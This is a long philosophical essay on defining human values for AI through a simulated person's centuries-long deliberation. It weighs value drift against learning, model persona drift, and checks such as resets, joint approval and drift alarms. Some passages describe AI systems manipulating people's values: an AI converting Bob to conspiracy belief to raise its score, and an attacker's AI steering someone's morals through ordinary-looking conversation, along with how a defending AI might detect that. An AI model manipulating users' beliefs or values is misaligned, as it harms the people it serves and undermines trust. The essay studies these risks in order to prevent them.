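We can't infer from these experiments how fast a person would drift. The Mars-500 crew stayed sane for 520 days, whereas two copies of Claude turned to cosmic unity after about 30 turns of conversation. Most of the experiments also measured how a model spoke or whether it obeyed a typed instruction, not convictions held since childhood. A short reminder can change how a model speaks at once, but few people change that quickly in either direction. The problem of shared blind spots carries over better to people, because identical copies have the same weaknesses whether they are copies of a program or a person.

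If the AI used a language model to predict Ruth, the model's drift would become part of the prediction. The AI could then act on the conclusions of a simulated Ruth who had gone insane, even if the real Ruth would have stayed sane for a century.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews earlier research on how well models keep to an assigned character. One study found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. In another, models gradually stopped following a user's constraints and returned to their default style. A simulated Ruth could begin as a stubborn woman with no interest in insects and end as a polite assistant who sees merit in every view. Her reasoning might still contain no contradictions, and fresh copies might all agree with her because they would be drifting towards the same default.

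The designers could check the model against the real Ruth by asking both the same questions for a week, or for several years. After that they would have no real Ruth of the right age and experience to compare it with. They could keep restarting the model with a full description of her, which should keep it closer to her character. But the description would show Ruth as she was on the first day, and the AI needs to predict what she would think after a hundred years of learning.

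## Who can judge whether a change of values is drift or learning?

Even if we could predict Ruth's conclusions perfectly, we would not know whether she had learned or drifted. Suppose that on the first day, Ruth would give the last dose of a medicine to her sister even if it could save nine strangers instead. After 200 years of thought, she would use it to save two strangers rather than her sister. She explains that strangers have sisters too, and that her own sister's life isn't worth more than anyone else's just because they are related. Her reasoning passes every test she accepted at the start.

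That may be a good reason to change. But Ruth's sister isn't in the simulation, so Ruth hasn't seen her for 200 years, and all her friends there admire impartiality. Ruth may have learned something if the argument changed her mind, but she has drifted if she simply stopped missing her sister and picked up her friends' views, and she may not know which happened.

### Ruth on the first day

The designers chose Ruth for the values she had when they recorded her, which is a good reason to let the Ruth they recorded be the judge. The simulation cannot have corrupted her yet. If she would be appalled to learn that the AI will let her sister die to save two strangers, it is hard to claim that the AI is serving her values.

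Letting the first Ruth judge doesn't rule out change. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes Giang, who values seriousness and thinks joking is a waste of time. He would still like to care a little less about seriousness, and expects that he will if he spends more time with his friend Gail. Similarly, the first Ruth might love her sister and still wish to be fairer to strangers.

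It isn't obvious that the wish should override the love. Joe Carlsmith raises this problem in *On the limits of idealized values*, an essay on the view that what you should value depends on what an idealized version of you would value. In one example, Harriet wants her co-worker to suffer but wishes she didn't. Most people would side with her wish, but Carlsmith asks why a desire about desires should win when both are just desires. Perhaps people side with the wish because it is kinder, but that wouldn't help Ruth much, since she has to choose between kindness to her sister and kindness to strangers.

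The first Ruth also hasn't heard the arguments, and for that reason one commenter, Lukas Gloor, would have denied the first self in Armstrong's chain a vote. Gloor added that a conclusion may look absurd to the first self only because that self hasn't noticed that its present values imply something even stranger. Population ethics, which asks how to compare futures with different numbers of people, gives this some support. A reply under the post cites proofs that every theory in the field violates at least one requirement that seems obvious. Horror at a conclusion is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning went wrong.

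Letting the starting self veto changes to its values would protect a bigot's bigotry along with the rest of his values. Another commenter compared such a veto to children who foresee that as adults they will care more about work and less about play, and so treat growing up as a problem to solve. Someone replied that adults mostly worry about work because they have to pay for the life they enjoyed as children. If so, the children are partly right to object, because some of the change comes from circumstances rather than insight. The first Ruth could likewise object that she lost touch with her sister partly because of her circumstances.

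*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) compares eight ways for an AI to serve someone whose preferences change, and finds serious flaws in all of them. An AI that sticks to a person's initial preferences can trap the person in them. In one example, Bob wants to see conspiracy theories only when he already believes them, but an AI can make him a believer by showing them to him. If the AI happens to learn Bob's preferences while he is a believer, it will keep him one, and it will convert him again if he ever stops believing.

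An AI that serves a person's initial preferences can also produce someone who hates the result. In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so the AI pushes him into poetry. This changes him into a man who can't stand being a poet, but the AI keeps encouraging him.

The first Ruth would call her later indifference to family drift. She would probably say so even if the argument behind it were excellent.

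### Ruth after 200 years

The later Ruth has heard the argument and lived through the change, which matters if people can learn some things only by experience. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014), which helped shape Pettigrew's book, that an experience such as becoming a parent can teach you something you couldn't have known beforehand and also change what you care about. You then can't compare the options properly in advance, because you don't know what one of them is like. Pettigrew struggled for more than a decade over whether to adopt a child, after watching friends become parents and start to value time with their children above time with friends.

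After two centuries among people who began as strangers, Ruth may know something about caring for strangers that she couldn't have known at the start. But she can no longer easily recall what it was like to have a sister who phoned every Sunday, so the first Ruth knows more about that.

The later Ruth's approval proves little by itself, because a corrupted self would approve too. As Carlsmith puts it, "Self-ratification is too cheap."

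Even a sane and loving later self can be a poor judge of an earlier choice. In an example of Pettigrew's, Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will have an extremely high chance of developing an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no risk. But if she doesn't wait, she will love her child and wouldn't exchange it for any other, so she will be glad she went ahead, and that doesn't show she chose well. Cheragh, who is thinking of writing a novel, will regret either choice. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise and she will wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't, her standards will stay where they are and she will wish she had.

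Pettigrew's example of Fernando gives another reason to doubt the later self. Fernando's pension scheme offers to send 10 percent of his payments irrevocably to effective charities once he retires. He would like to accept, but he expects that by then he will want the money to go to his children. His values will move towards his family, whereas Ruth's move away from hers, so anyone who trusts later selves on principle has to favour family in his case and strangers in Ruth's. People who trust only one of these changes are probably judging by their existing views about family.

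Trusting a person's later selves to judge also gives an AI a reason to change those selves. Suppose Bob rates each exposure to conspiracy theories as it happens. He rates the first at −100 and every later one at +100, because by then he believes the theories. The total is zero after two exposures and positive from the third onwards, so an AI that maximizes it will convert him. If only his final self judges, Carroll and colleagues find that converting him raises the AI's score from the first exposure.

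If the later Ruth were the only judge, the loss of her special concern for family would count as learning, even if her sister's absence was its only cause.

### Changes that both accept

The designers could instead return to sign-off, which requires both Ruths to endorse a change. Here is how that might work for four changes, assuming the later Ruth is happy with all of them.

| What Ruth comes to believe | The first Ruth's reaction | Result |
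|---|---|---|
| Insects matter, because they feel pain | Accepts it once she sees the evidence | Goes through |
| Her sister matters no more than a stranger | Rejects it | Blocked |
| People of a faith she grew up despising deserve equal respect | Rejects it | Blocked |
| Lazy people deserve no help | Accepts it, as she never liked them | Goes through |

Requiring joint approval blocks both the change about Ruth's sister, which may be drift, and the change about the despised faith, which looks like clear progress. It allows a harsher view of lazy people because the first Ruth already had the prejudice behind it. Joint approval therefore gives some protection against new faults but hardly any against faults the first Ruth already had.

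Carroll and colleagues propose a similar rule for an AI's actions. Let θ be a state of mind that the person could reach, π a plan for the AI, and EU_θ(π) the expected value of the plan as judged from that state of mind. The plan is acceptable only if:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ

The AI picks an acceptable plan that it can't improve by the standards of one state of mind without making it worse by those of another. In Ruth's case, it could manufacture a thousand more doses of the medicine, which both Ruths would welcome. But with only one dose, it would have to leave the medicine where it was, because taking it from the sister would offend the first Ruth and taking it from the strangers would offend the later one.

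The rule covers every state of mind the person could reach, so the Ruth who obeys a beetle would also get a veto. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in many settings, including Bob's, doing nothing may be the only acceptable plan. The rule is safer than letting one self decide, but deliberation isn't much use if it usually ends in inaction.

A compromise might do better than a veto. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a short account of the book, Pettigrew suggests treating yourself as a collective of selves with different values. In the book, Pettigrew combines their values in a weighted average. Suppose the first Ruth counts her sister as ten strangers and the later Ruth counts her as one. With equal weights, the sister counts as 5.5 strangers, so the AI would save her over five strangers but not over six.

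Neither Ruth holds that view, though the same is true of many compromises between people. Setting the weights is harder, and Pettigrew devotes the second part of the book to it. Weighting each self by how long it lasts would let a view gain influence just by being held for longer, without any new argument. If Ruth counted her sister as ten strangers for the first century and as one for the second, this method also gives 5.5. But if she goes on thinking until year 1,000 without changing her mind again, the average falls to 1.9, and the AI would let her sister die to save two strangers.

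### What caused the change

The designers could also ask how Ruth came to hold her current values, regardless of what those values are. Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that human values change, sometimes legitimately and sometimes not, and that AI systems should avoid causing illegitimate changes or preventing legitimate ones.

Ammann illustrates the difference with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert, suspects that he is missing something, and spends weeks listening until he loves the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love it. Daniel directed the change himself and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it, while Elsa had much less control. Finley, who comes to love jazz because a recommendation system keeps suggesting videos about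 it, falls somewhere in between.

Ruth resembles Finley. She chose to study the argument for impartiality and could have stopped, but she didn't choose to lose her sister, and she may not have noticed how the loss affected her. The designers could include a simulated sister for Ruth to visit whenever she suspects that she is growing cold.

The designers could also test what caused the change. Suppose 100 copies of Ruth hear the argument while living near a simulated sister, and another 100 live without the sister and never hear it. If 80 in the first group and only 5 in the second give up their special concern for family, the argument probably caused most of the change. If the figures are reversed, the sister's absence probably did. The designers might have trouble stopping the second group from thinking of the argument themselves, but they would learn more from even a rough version of this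 test than from asking Ruth for her reasons.

Knowing what caused a change of values doesn't show that the argument for it is good. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors and regularly turns altruists into egoists. Its readers and an altruist who hasn't read it agree that the novel caused the change, but the readers think it has shown them a more compelling way to live, while the altruist may call it brainwashing.

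One way to test a method of persuasion is to ask whether it would have worked for any conclusion. An orator who can convince people of anything is a poor guide to what they should believe. Carlsmith finds the test inadequate, because some harmful ideas may persuade people through their particular content, as the novel does. He also notes that attachment to a family doesn't depend much on which family it is. Ruth would have loved whichever sister she grew up with, so the test casts more doubt on the love she lost than on the argument that replaced it, and the first Ruth would not want a test for drift to do that.

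Ammann's standard also rules out some good changes. A commenter compared such changes to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. Ammann accepted that the standard would forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless people could back out, but thought that abandoning legitimacy would risk much worse.

Others have suggested judging a change of values by its speed. One participant in a discussion of value drift thought it unhealthy either to adopt a new ideology every day or to keep the same one from age 12 to 80. That sounds right for ordinary lives, but nobody knows how fast a healthy person's values change over 200 years. Carroll and colleagues consider judging an AI's actions by the values the person would have had without its influence. Ruth in year 200 would be dead without the simulation, so this standard can't be applied to her.

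### Measuring the push of an argument

Wei Dai and Christiano discussed whether an AI could detect bad influence as it happens. Dai imagined an attacker who instructs an AI to hold normal-looking conversations with Christiano until he adopts some moral theory. Christiano's own AI is there to protect him, but these conversations look like ordinary discussions of ethics.

Dai considered a filter that learns what an uncorrupted person would naturally say and flags anything unusual. But honest people sometimes change their minds in unusual ways. Before you shared a new moral idea with a friend, your AI might warn you that the friend's AI would flag it as a sign of corruption. Moral progress would then depend on which ideas the filters classed as normal.

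Christiano preferred to examine the effects of each message. Let X be the judgement he would reach after ideal deliberation, and X′ the one he actually reaches. If a message predictably pushes X′ in one direction, an AI that knows as much as the attacker does can predict the push and correct for it, just as you can subtract two kilos from the reading of a scale you know reads two kilos high.

In one version of the attack, the attacker drafts several natural remarks each time and sends the most persuasive. Suppose each natural remark moves Ruth's view by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one point. After 100 such remarks, she would typically be about 10 points from where she started. If an attacker picked the most persuasive of ten every time, each remark would move her about 1.5 points on average, and she would end up about 150 points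 away. A defender could notice this, because nearly every remark would push her the same way.

But good arguments can cause steady movement too. Christiano granted that a defender might be unable to tell an attack from sound reasoning, although he thought this would happen only when the right answer depended on things other people knew and the defender didn't. Dai was more worried about philosophical mistakes that neither Christiano nor his AI could recognize.

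Christiano also listed the lack of a definition of ideal deliberation as a complication. In Ruth's case this is the central problem, because the designers intended her 200 years of thought to be the ideal deliberation. To work out how far her friends led her away from ideal deliberation, the designers would need to know what it would have looked like.

### Disagreeing with other people

People who disagree about colours face a similar problem and usually solve it. On many accounts, something is red if it would look red to normal observers in normal conditions. Philip Pettit's *A theory of normal and ideal conditions* (1999) notes that philosophers commonly defend formulas like this for moral and other evaluative concepts. These formulas are useful only if people can tell which conditions are normal.

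On Pettit's account, people discover this by resolving disagreements with one another and conflicts between their own judgements at different times. Suppose a coat looks black in the shop and navy in the street. You assume something interfered with one of the views, look for it, and blame the lighting in the shop. Over time, people learn that dim light and tinted glasses are bad for judging colours, without having started from a list of such conditions.

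Something similar happens with values. People have learned to distrust decisions they make in a rage. They also treat both closeness and distance as sources of error. Courts don't let judges try their own relatives, which seems to support the later Ruth, but people also think something has gone wrong with a parent who feels nothing special for their child.

Ruth could do some of this alone. She can compare her judgements on different days, notice that she is harsher when she is tired, and discount what she decides at night. But she can only detect the effects of conditions that vary. A colour-blind person who had always lived alone might never find out, because red and green would look alike every day. Ruth has been without her sister since the simulation began, so she can't learn how the absence has affected her judgement by comparing year 150 with year 200. If she compares year 200 with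 the first day, she will find a disagreement, but she won't know which judgements she made under worse conditions.

Talking to other people would help Ruth if they were varied enough. She could talk to people who live with their sisters, people who have fallen out with them and people who never had a sister, and see whether their views of family follow a pattern. Her friends can't help with this because they all admire impartiality. Once everyone in a town agrees, there are no longer any disagreements that could expose the town's mistakes.

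Even good companions might not be able to settle whether a change of values is drift or learning. Mohists and Confucians argued in ancient China about whether people should care equally for everyone or more for their own families, and philosophers still disagree. When people disagree about a colour, they usually find the cause, such as bad lighting, fairly quickly. Nobody has found a similar cause for the disagreement about family in more than two thousand years, so it is reasonable to wonder whether either side is making a mistake.

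### If there is no fact to find

Carlsmith examines a view that assumes no values exist independently of what people care about, so the idealized self has to supply the standard. But there are many ways to idealize a person, and he doubts that anything outside the person's own values can determine which is right.

Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, to show how far apart the results might be. Galaxy Joe wants a world of tiny mirror-like machines that compute something the present Joe can't understand. The present Joe feels drawn towards a world of happy puppies, which galaxy Joe tells him would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith asks whether there is a fact about which of them is right.

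More checking doesn't seem to provide a judge. Ten copies of you could think for a thousand years, taking only steps that another ten copies would endorse after a thousand years of thought. Carlsmith asks why not a hundred copies, or a billion years, and compares choosing these numbers to a game of naming the largest number.

Carlsmith concludes that the choice among idealizations is partly up to us. A friend of his was distressed by the thought that his ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend is free to reject that self, even if every method of idealizing him leads to it. On this view, once everyone knows what caused Ruth's change and has heard the argument, there may be nothing more to discover about whether she drifted, but somebody still has to decide whether to follow her.

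This could be giving up too soon. A commenter compared the view Carlsmith examines to the idea that you should believe whatever an idealized version of you would believe about mathematics. That idea might have been a useful stopgap when people were more confused about mathematics, but better accounts have replaced it, and the same could happen in ethics. Carlsmith replied that he used to think of idealization as a stopgap too, because he expected it to work tolerably well whether or not independent values exist.

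He still thinks some values are mistaken. Few of his possible ideal selves would want to torture cats or eat as many bricks as they can, so he can call both a mistake without deciding which self to follow. Similarly, an idealized Ruth would reject the orders from the beetle under almost any sensible way of idealizing her, but different ways might well lead to different conclusions about her sister.

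Christiano, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, agreed that idealization doesn't work as a definition of what is good. He still thought it useful for people who are too busy trying to prevent catastrophe to work out what is good themselves, and hoped to proceed by small steps, each approved at the step before. He expected this to help with the most obvious and urgent problems, such as the risk of extinction, and then to leave people with hard questions about which idealization is best.

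Carlsmith can keep choosing for as long as he lives, but an AI acts on whatever the definition returns, so someone has to decide beforehand how far it should follow the later Ruths. The real Ruth has a good claim to decide this for her own values, although the result will also affect strangers who never agreed to it. She could let the AI act on conclusions that nearly every version of her shares, such as the need for more medicine. The AI could then give her the argument about her sister to think over for a few years, while she still sees her sister every week.

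## Do the checks build in the values being sought?

Someone has to decide beforehand how far the AI should follow the later Ruths, and that is a moral decision. Many of the smaller decisions about resets, reviewers, alarms and stopping rules are moral decisions too. Designers who add these checks to protect Ruth's answer may therefore shape part of it with their own values.

If a check rejects conclusions because of their content, the result depends on the values of whoever wrote the check. But a check based only on how Ruth reached a conclusion may miss the drift that matters.

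Suppose Ruth concludes in 60 percent of runs that her sister matters no more than a stranger, in 30 percent that her sister counts as much as a few strangers, and in 10 percent that she should always save her sister. The designers add a rule against any answer that would let the sister die to save strangers, and they roll Ruth back until a run passes. This takes ten attempts on average, and every accepted answer puts the sister first. The designers could have written that answer into the AI without simulating Ruth.

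If they instead accept any run in which Ruth heard both sides and made no logical errors, they could easily accept the Ruth who stopped caring about her sister after 200 years without seeing her.

People can easily judge a method by its results without noticing that they are doing so. A commenter on Armstrong's post about his seven imagined selves wrote that if his own extrapolated opinion is only chaotic drift, he must be extrapolating it wrong. But he would know it was drift only by looking at where he ended up and disliking it.

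Rules that never mention a conclusion can still favour some conclusions over others. A weekly reset favours values that Ruth can explain in writing over values that people learn by living with them. Reviewers with a one-hour briefing favour whatever sounds sensible on first hearing. If the designers recorded Ruth just after a quarrel with her sister, a drift alarm would protect the grudge, and the lower its threshold, the further she could move from it. A rule that waits for 50 unchanged years favours opinions that nobody is inclined to reconsider.

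Another commenter under Armstrong's post cited the philosopher Hilary Putnam for the point that a person may value having made a choice freely herself. If Ruth does, an AI goes against that value just by predicting her answer for her.

### A watch that makes its own time

Philosophers have debated a similar charge against theories that define what is good for a person as what they would want under ideal conditions, such as being fully informed. In *Why Idealize?*, Enoch (2005) asks what justifies using ideal conditions rather than actual ones.

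In Enoch's example, you charge a watch's battery because there is a correct time, and a watch with a weak battery might show the wrong one. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery wouldn't matter, because whatever the watch showed would be right. Improving a procedure makes obvious sense only when the procedure is supposed to find something that exists independently of it.

The same reasoning applies to Ruth. If her final conclusion is what makes something valuable, it is unclear what the safeguards protect. If they protect her from getting the answer wrong, something other than her conclusion must make an answer right, and the designers should be able to say what.

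Enoch also considers the defence that ideal conditions give more plausible answers than people's actual desires do. He grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that a theory needs further support, because people could construct many theories that give the same answers. Designers who kept adding checks until Ruth's conclusions looked sensible would face the same objection.

The designers can avoid this problem by saying that Ruth's values, or the moral facts, already exist and that the deliberation is only a way to measure them. It then makes sense to add checks that keep the measurement accurate. But the AI would not treat the deliberation as a measurement. Its goal is whatever the definition returns, so if the answer is wrong, the AI has no reason to look for another way to measure those values or facts.

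### Cleansing the palate

In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) defends ideal conditions without assuming that values exist independently of what people want. He argues that the purpose of these conditions is to show people accurately what they are choosing. For example, someone who wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they would make each other miserable, wants the marriage she imagines rather than the one she would get.

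Sobel compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have the taster cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that leftover toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. They can do all this double-blind, without knowing or caring which flavour wins. They are trying to get the facts right about what each flavour tastes like, and those facts exist before the test.

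This is a good defence of some of Ruth's safeguards. Resets resemble cleansing the palate, shuffling the arguments resembles varying the flavours, and saving Ruth on different days helps account for differences like hunger. The designers can also imitate the double-blind conditions by deciding on every check before they see any conclusions.

It doesn't defend a limit on how far Ruth may move from her baseline. Such a limit would be like throwing out a taste test whenever the taster prefers a flavour she used to dislike.

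Sobel also doubts that philosophers chose ideal conditions to get the answers they wanted, because hardly anyone can tell what a fully informed person would want. Similarly, designers would find it hard to steer 200 years of thought toward specific conclusions. But they can predict that an alarm at 80 percent agreement with the baseline would generally keep Ruth near her first-day views.

The ice cream analogy has limits, because a long deliberation may change Ruth a great deal, while tasting vanilla doesn't change the taster. Sobel himself had earlier pointed out that nobody can experience all their possible first kisses, since after a few kisses the next one can't feel like a first. Similarly, Ruth can't easily know both what it is like to see her sister every Sunday and what it is like to have lived without her for two centuries.

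Accurate information also settles only some questions. Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* gives eight examples of people whose values seem to need correcting, and he finds that only one is a straightforward mistake about facts: Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot. In another example, Giovanni believes that he must ruin an expensive suit to save a drowning child, that he may buy such a suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the cases. He has to give up one of these beliefs, and learning more facts about the cases may not help him decide which.

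Dale Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, argues that both sides have overlooked how different the purposes of idealization can be. Safeguards also differ in purpose, and giving Ruth better information is easier to justify than keeping her close to her old values. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch replies to Sobel that idealization still hasn't been justified.

### Faults that outsiders can see

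Armstrong makes a more practical version of the charge. People can already say how a simulated deliberation might go wrong, for example that social pressure might change the people inside for the worse, and that certain precautions should prevent this but can't guarantee it. Armstrong concludes that the deliberation can't define human values, because if it did, nobody could coherently say that it might get them wrong.

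The argument is sound, but a process can be useful without being a definition. Doctors rely on thermometers although they know thermometers can break, and they know enough about fever to notice an absurd reading. An AI that has only Ruth's answer may not know enough about her values to notice if that answer is absurd.

Armstrong therefore wants a better theory of what human values are. Such a theory could let designers automate the search for failures and include that search in the definition, but this would put more of the designers' views into the checks. Under his remedy, designers would still build in some values, but they would understand what they were building in.

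### Keeping only the reasoning

June Ku, who has tried to write an ethical goal for AI as computer code, would leave out the simulated person. In the discussion of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart*, Ku objects that Christiano's 2012 proposal simulates someone's biases along with their reasoning. To Ku, the mechanisms for keeping that person sane and true to their values then seem "like epicycles trying to correct for garbage input". (Epicycles were the extra circles ancient astronomers added to planetary orbits to make a mistaken model fit.) Choosing a more virtuous person doesn't satisfy Ku either, because even the most virtuous people in history turn out to have had glaring moral flaws.

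Ku proposes to extract the norms by which people reason and to work out what follows from those. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and of the brains in it. In outline, the program does the following:

1. It looks for a decision algorithm, a description of someone's beliefs, preferences and ways of choosing, that matches the causal structure of their brain.
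2. It favours algorithms that describe the person's behaviour concisely and interpret them charitably, which roughly means as reasonable.
3. It works out what the person's thoughts refer to, starting from their sense data.
4. It considers many ways the person could go on thinking and combines the values they would reach. A line of thought gets more weight if it better satisfies the person's own higher-order standards, meaning their standards for how to decide, and less if it distorts their values in unrelated ways.

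This would be an improvement in one respect, because nobody would have to spend 200 years in a virtual town, where they could become lonely, take up new interests or lose touch with family.

But the objection that the checks build in the values being sought still applies. To interpret Ruth charitably, the program needs a standard of reasonableness, and that standard affects whether it treats her special love for her sister as a value or a bias. It also needs criteria for how much distortion is too much and which changes count as unrelated.

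Here is a heavily simplified example with invented numbers. Suppose Ruth's thinking could go in two directions. In one, her sister ends up counting as one stranger. This satisfies her higher-order standards well (0.9) but distorts many other values (0.5). In the other, her sister counts as ten strangers, which satisfies the standards less well (0.6) but causes little distortion (0.1). The program weights each direction as follows:

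weight = satisfaction − p × distortion

The designers choose p, the penalty for distortion. If p is 0.2, the weights are 0.8 and 0.58, and the sister counts as about 4.8 strangers in the weighted average. If p is 1, the weights are 0.4 and 0.5, and she counts as 6. The AI would therefore let her die to save five strangers if p is 0.2, but not if p is 1.

Even the first two steps depend on how the designers tell the program to describe people. A commenter argued that a being able to predict every particle in Ruth's brain would not need to think of her as having wants, so when Ku looks for the better explanation of a brain, we should ask whom it is better for. The commenter would tell such a being to model people by their own standards. According to *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, a compromise among several people's preferences can also change depending on whether the program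 treats two outcomes as different or the same. In this early version, Ku assumed that the program already had a suitable way of dividing up the world.

Hambly and Yeo, in *Against Metasemantics-First Moral Epistemology*, question whether any such route can work. They argue that a theory of what moral words refer to can't justify moral conclusions by itself. If a program like Ku's gave the answer that torture is good, most people would decide that the program or the theory behind it was wrong, so they would be using their moral views to check the theory.

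Ku recognizes that the method might be brittle and suggests that the designers test whether the AI's theory matches what people mean by "ought", make the AI show its work, and see how it handles unrelated philosophical problems. These are sensible precautions, but to judge the AI's answers to other problems, the designers need answers they already trust. Ku's method needs fewer ad hoc fixes than Christiano's, but it still needs some.

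### Ten trillion starting points

Armstrong counted a process's endpoints, or attractors, because a small number suggests that the process determines the answer. He imagined a case with ten trillion starting points and a thousand attractors.

It takes about 43 yes-or-no questions to single out one of ten trillion possibilities, but only about ten to single out one of a thousand. The final answer therefore preserves less than a quarter of the information that distinguished the starting points.

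Losing that information isn't always bad. If Ruth and her worst enemy both thought about arithmetic for long enough, we would want them to agree. One commenter replied that a small number of attractors might mean that objective morality exists. Armstrong answered that if there were a thousand attractors instead of one, this kind of moral realism would certainly be wrong and the process clearly flawed.

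"Clearly" is too strong, because there may be few acceptable endpoints and, as one participant noted, morality might allow several right answers. Similarly, strong chess players return to a fairly small number of openings, even though beginners can play badly in countless ways.

The number of attractors may also depend on the method of reflection. A commenter compared extrapolation, which changes ordinary desires to fit higher-order ones, with reflective equilibrium, which adjusts both until they are consistent. If Ruth loves her sister but wishes to be more impartial, extrapolation would weaken her love, while reflective equilibrium might also weaken the wish. The commenter thought reflective equilibrium would change people less overall, but admitted it might still have few attractors.

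The designers learn more from counting attractors if they vary both the person and the process. For example, they could simulate Ruth and Otto, a man who starts out caring only about his own village, first with weekly resets and then with yearly ones.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Ruth and Otto disagree under both schedules, and neither changes their answer | Their starting values decide |
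| They agree under each schedule, but the two schedules give different answers | The process decides |
| All four runs give the same answer | It may be true, or Ruth and Otto may share a weakness, or both schedules may have the same fault |

The last row is the least conclusive. More people and more varied processes would make a shared fault less likely.

### Changing one safeguard at a time

The designers can test a single safeguard in much the same way, by changing its setting and seeing whether Ruth's answer changes. Karnofsky suggests in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* that people who existed as software could make temporary copies of themselves to hear the same argument from speakers of different apparent race or gender. If the copies reached different conclusions, the person would learn something about their prejudices. The designers could similarly use copies of Ruth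 to look for biases in the safeguards.

For example, they could run 100 copies of Ruth with weekly resets and 100 with monthly resets. If 60 copies in the first group and 56 in the second want to protect every insect, the difference could easily be chance. If the numbers are 60 and 20, the reset schedule is strongly influencing what the copies believe about insects.

A working safeguard should sometimes change the answer. If the designers switch off the test that catches the version of Ruth who takes orders from a beetle, more answers influenced by the beetle will get through, and that is no objection to the test. It is more revealing to compare two settings that both seem reasonable. If nobody can explain why an alarm at 80 percent is better than one at 75, Ruth's view of her sister shouldn't depend on which the designers chose.

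If the answer changes between settings, the designers shouldn't pick the setting whose answer they prefer, since their own preferences would then decide the outcome. It would be better to set a rule in advance that the AI acts only on conclusions reached under every reasonable setting. The designers still have to decide which settings are reasonable, and they can't vary an assumption they haven't noticed. But this test takes little work compared with the rest of the project, and it would reveal some of the values the designers had built in by accident.

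### Frozen mistakes

Designers who worry about drift may make the checks so strict that Ruth can't learn anything. Karnofsky describes a virtual community whose software resets it, people included, whenever a different ruler or religion is about to take over. A dictator could use this to stay in power indefinitely, but a free society could use it to prevent anyone from ever abolishing basic rights. Both uses rest on the assumption that whoever sets up the software has the right values.

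Suppose Ruth starts with 100 moral views, 20 of them mistaken, and long thought would correct 15 of the mistakes. A moderate check blocks a third of these corrections and 80 percent of the drift. A strict check blocks all the drift and all but one of the corrections. The table shows how many mistaken views she ends up with if, without a check, drift would spoil 10 or 60 of her sound views.

| Check | Drift would spoil 10 views | Drift would spoil 60 views |
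|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 65 |
| Moderate | 12 | 22 |
| Strict | 19 | 19 |

The strict check is worse than no check when there is little drift, and slightly better than the moderate check when there is a lot. These numbers are made up, and the designers couldn't replace them with real ones without knowing which of Ruth's views are mistaken.

In an online debate about superintelligence and changing human values, one participant thought an AI should lock in people's terminal values, the things they want for their own sake, as soon as possible. The participant was responding to the opening post, which compared an AI that serves people's current values while also influencing those values to a self-driving car that steers by a weather vane on its own front. The participant argued that new facts can change what people want as a means to something else but shouldn't change their terminal values,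 so locking those in wouldn't block any real learning.

This works for some of Ruth's changes. She has always held that pain matters wherever it occurs, so a lock on that principle would still let her discover that insects count. But as the opening post's author replied, people often don't know which of their values are terminal. Lukas Gloor, the commenter who would have denied the first Armstrong a vote, also thinks people are too quick to call a value terminal, and that doing so can be self-fulfilling. If Ruth says on the first day that loyalty to family matters for its own sake, a lock would hold her to a claim she has barely examined.

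The person may also want their moral views to stay fixed. Wei Dai asked Ku what would happen if status games, such as competing to seem loyal to a cause, made people want to protect their moral views from further reflection. Ku replied that the algorithm would ignore such distortions and follow only correct reasoning from people's basic norms. That helps if the wish is just a by-product of the games. But if refusing to reconsider has become one of someone's higher-order standards, Ku's method would give extra weight to futures in which they never reconsider.

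### Leaving the safeguards to Ruth

The designers could avoid many of these decisions by letting Ruth design the safeguards, so that the values in them would at least be hers. Dai raised this possibility when Armstrong worried about ten thousand years of thought, asking whether the idealized person couldn't spend the first few years working out how to protect the rest against drift.

Armstrong replied that in the past few years he had found problems with such schemes that other people hadn't expected. He thought the scheme would have failed if one of those people had been the deliberator. People had told him about plans to simulate humans for long periods, and when he asked about value drift, he often found they hadn't considered it. This surprised Dai, who had been thinking about drift for years.

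Armstrong expected to fail if he tried to prevent his own drift using only what he had in the simulation, though he thought a well-organized group might succeed. He worried most about unforeseen differences between a simulation and ordinary research, because designers would probably fix the obvious ones before starting. An unforeseen difference could change Ruth during the years she had set aside for finding such flaws.

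In another discussion, someone defended delegation by pointing out that the people inside can also step back and look for faults. They could theorize about what might go wrong, then seal off part of the process and study it from outside. Any failure they could foresee and fix would then never occur. Armstrong called this an almost fully general counterargument, since people can answer any objection by leaving it to their wiser selves. But those selves might miss the problem, or find it only after altering themselves.

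Some arithmetic supports doing both. Suppose the plan has ten serious flaws and Ruth has an 80 percent chance of finding each one in time. Her chance of finding them all is about 11 percent. If outside critics independently have the same chance of finding each flaw before the deliberation begins, the chance that they and Ruth find all ten between them rises to about 66 percent. If the critics and Ruth share blind spots, the gain will be smaller.

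Armstrong wanted many people to look for flaws beforehand, partly because putting all those people into the simulation would create more chances for social trouble. Another participant thought the preparation didn't need to be complete, because the people inside could probably work out the rest if they knew a core set of considerations from the start. Armstrong agreed, and thought a theory of human values would supply part of that core.

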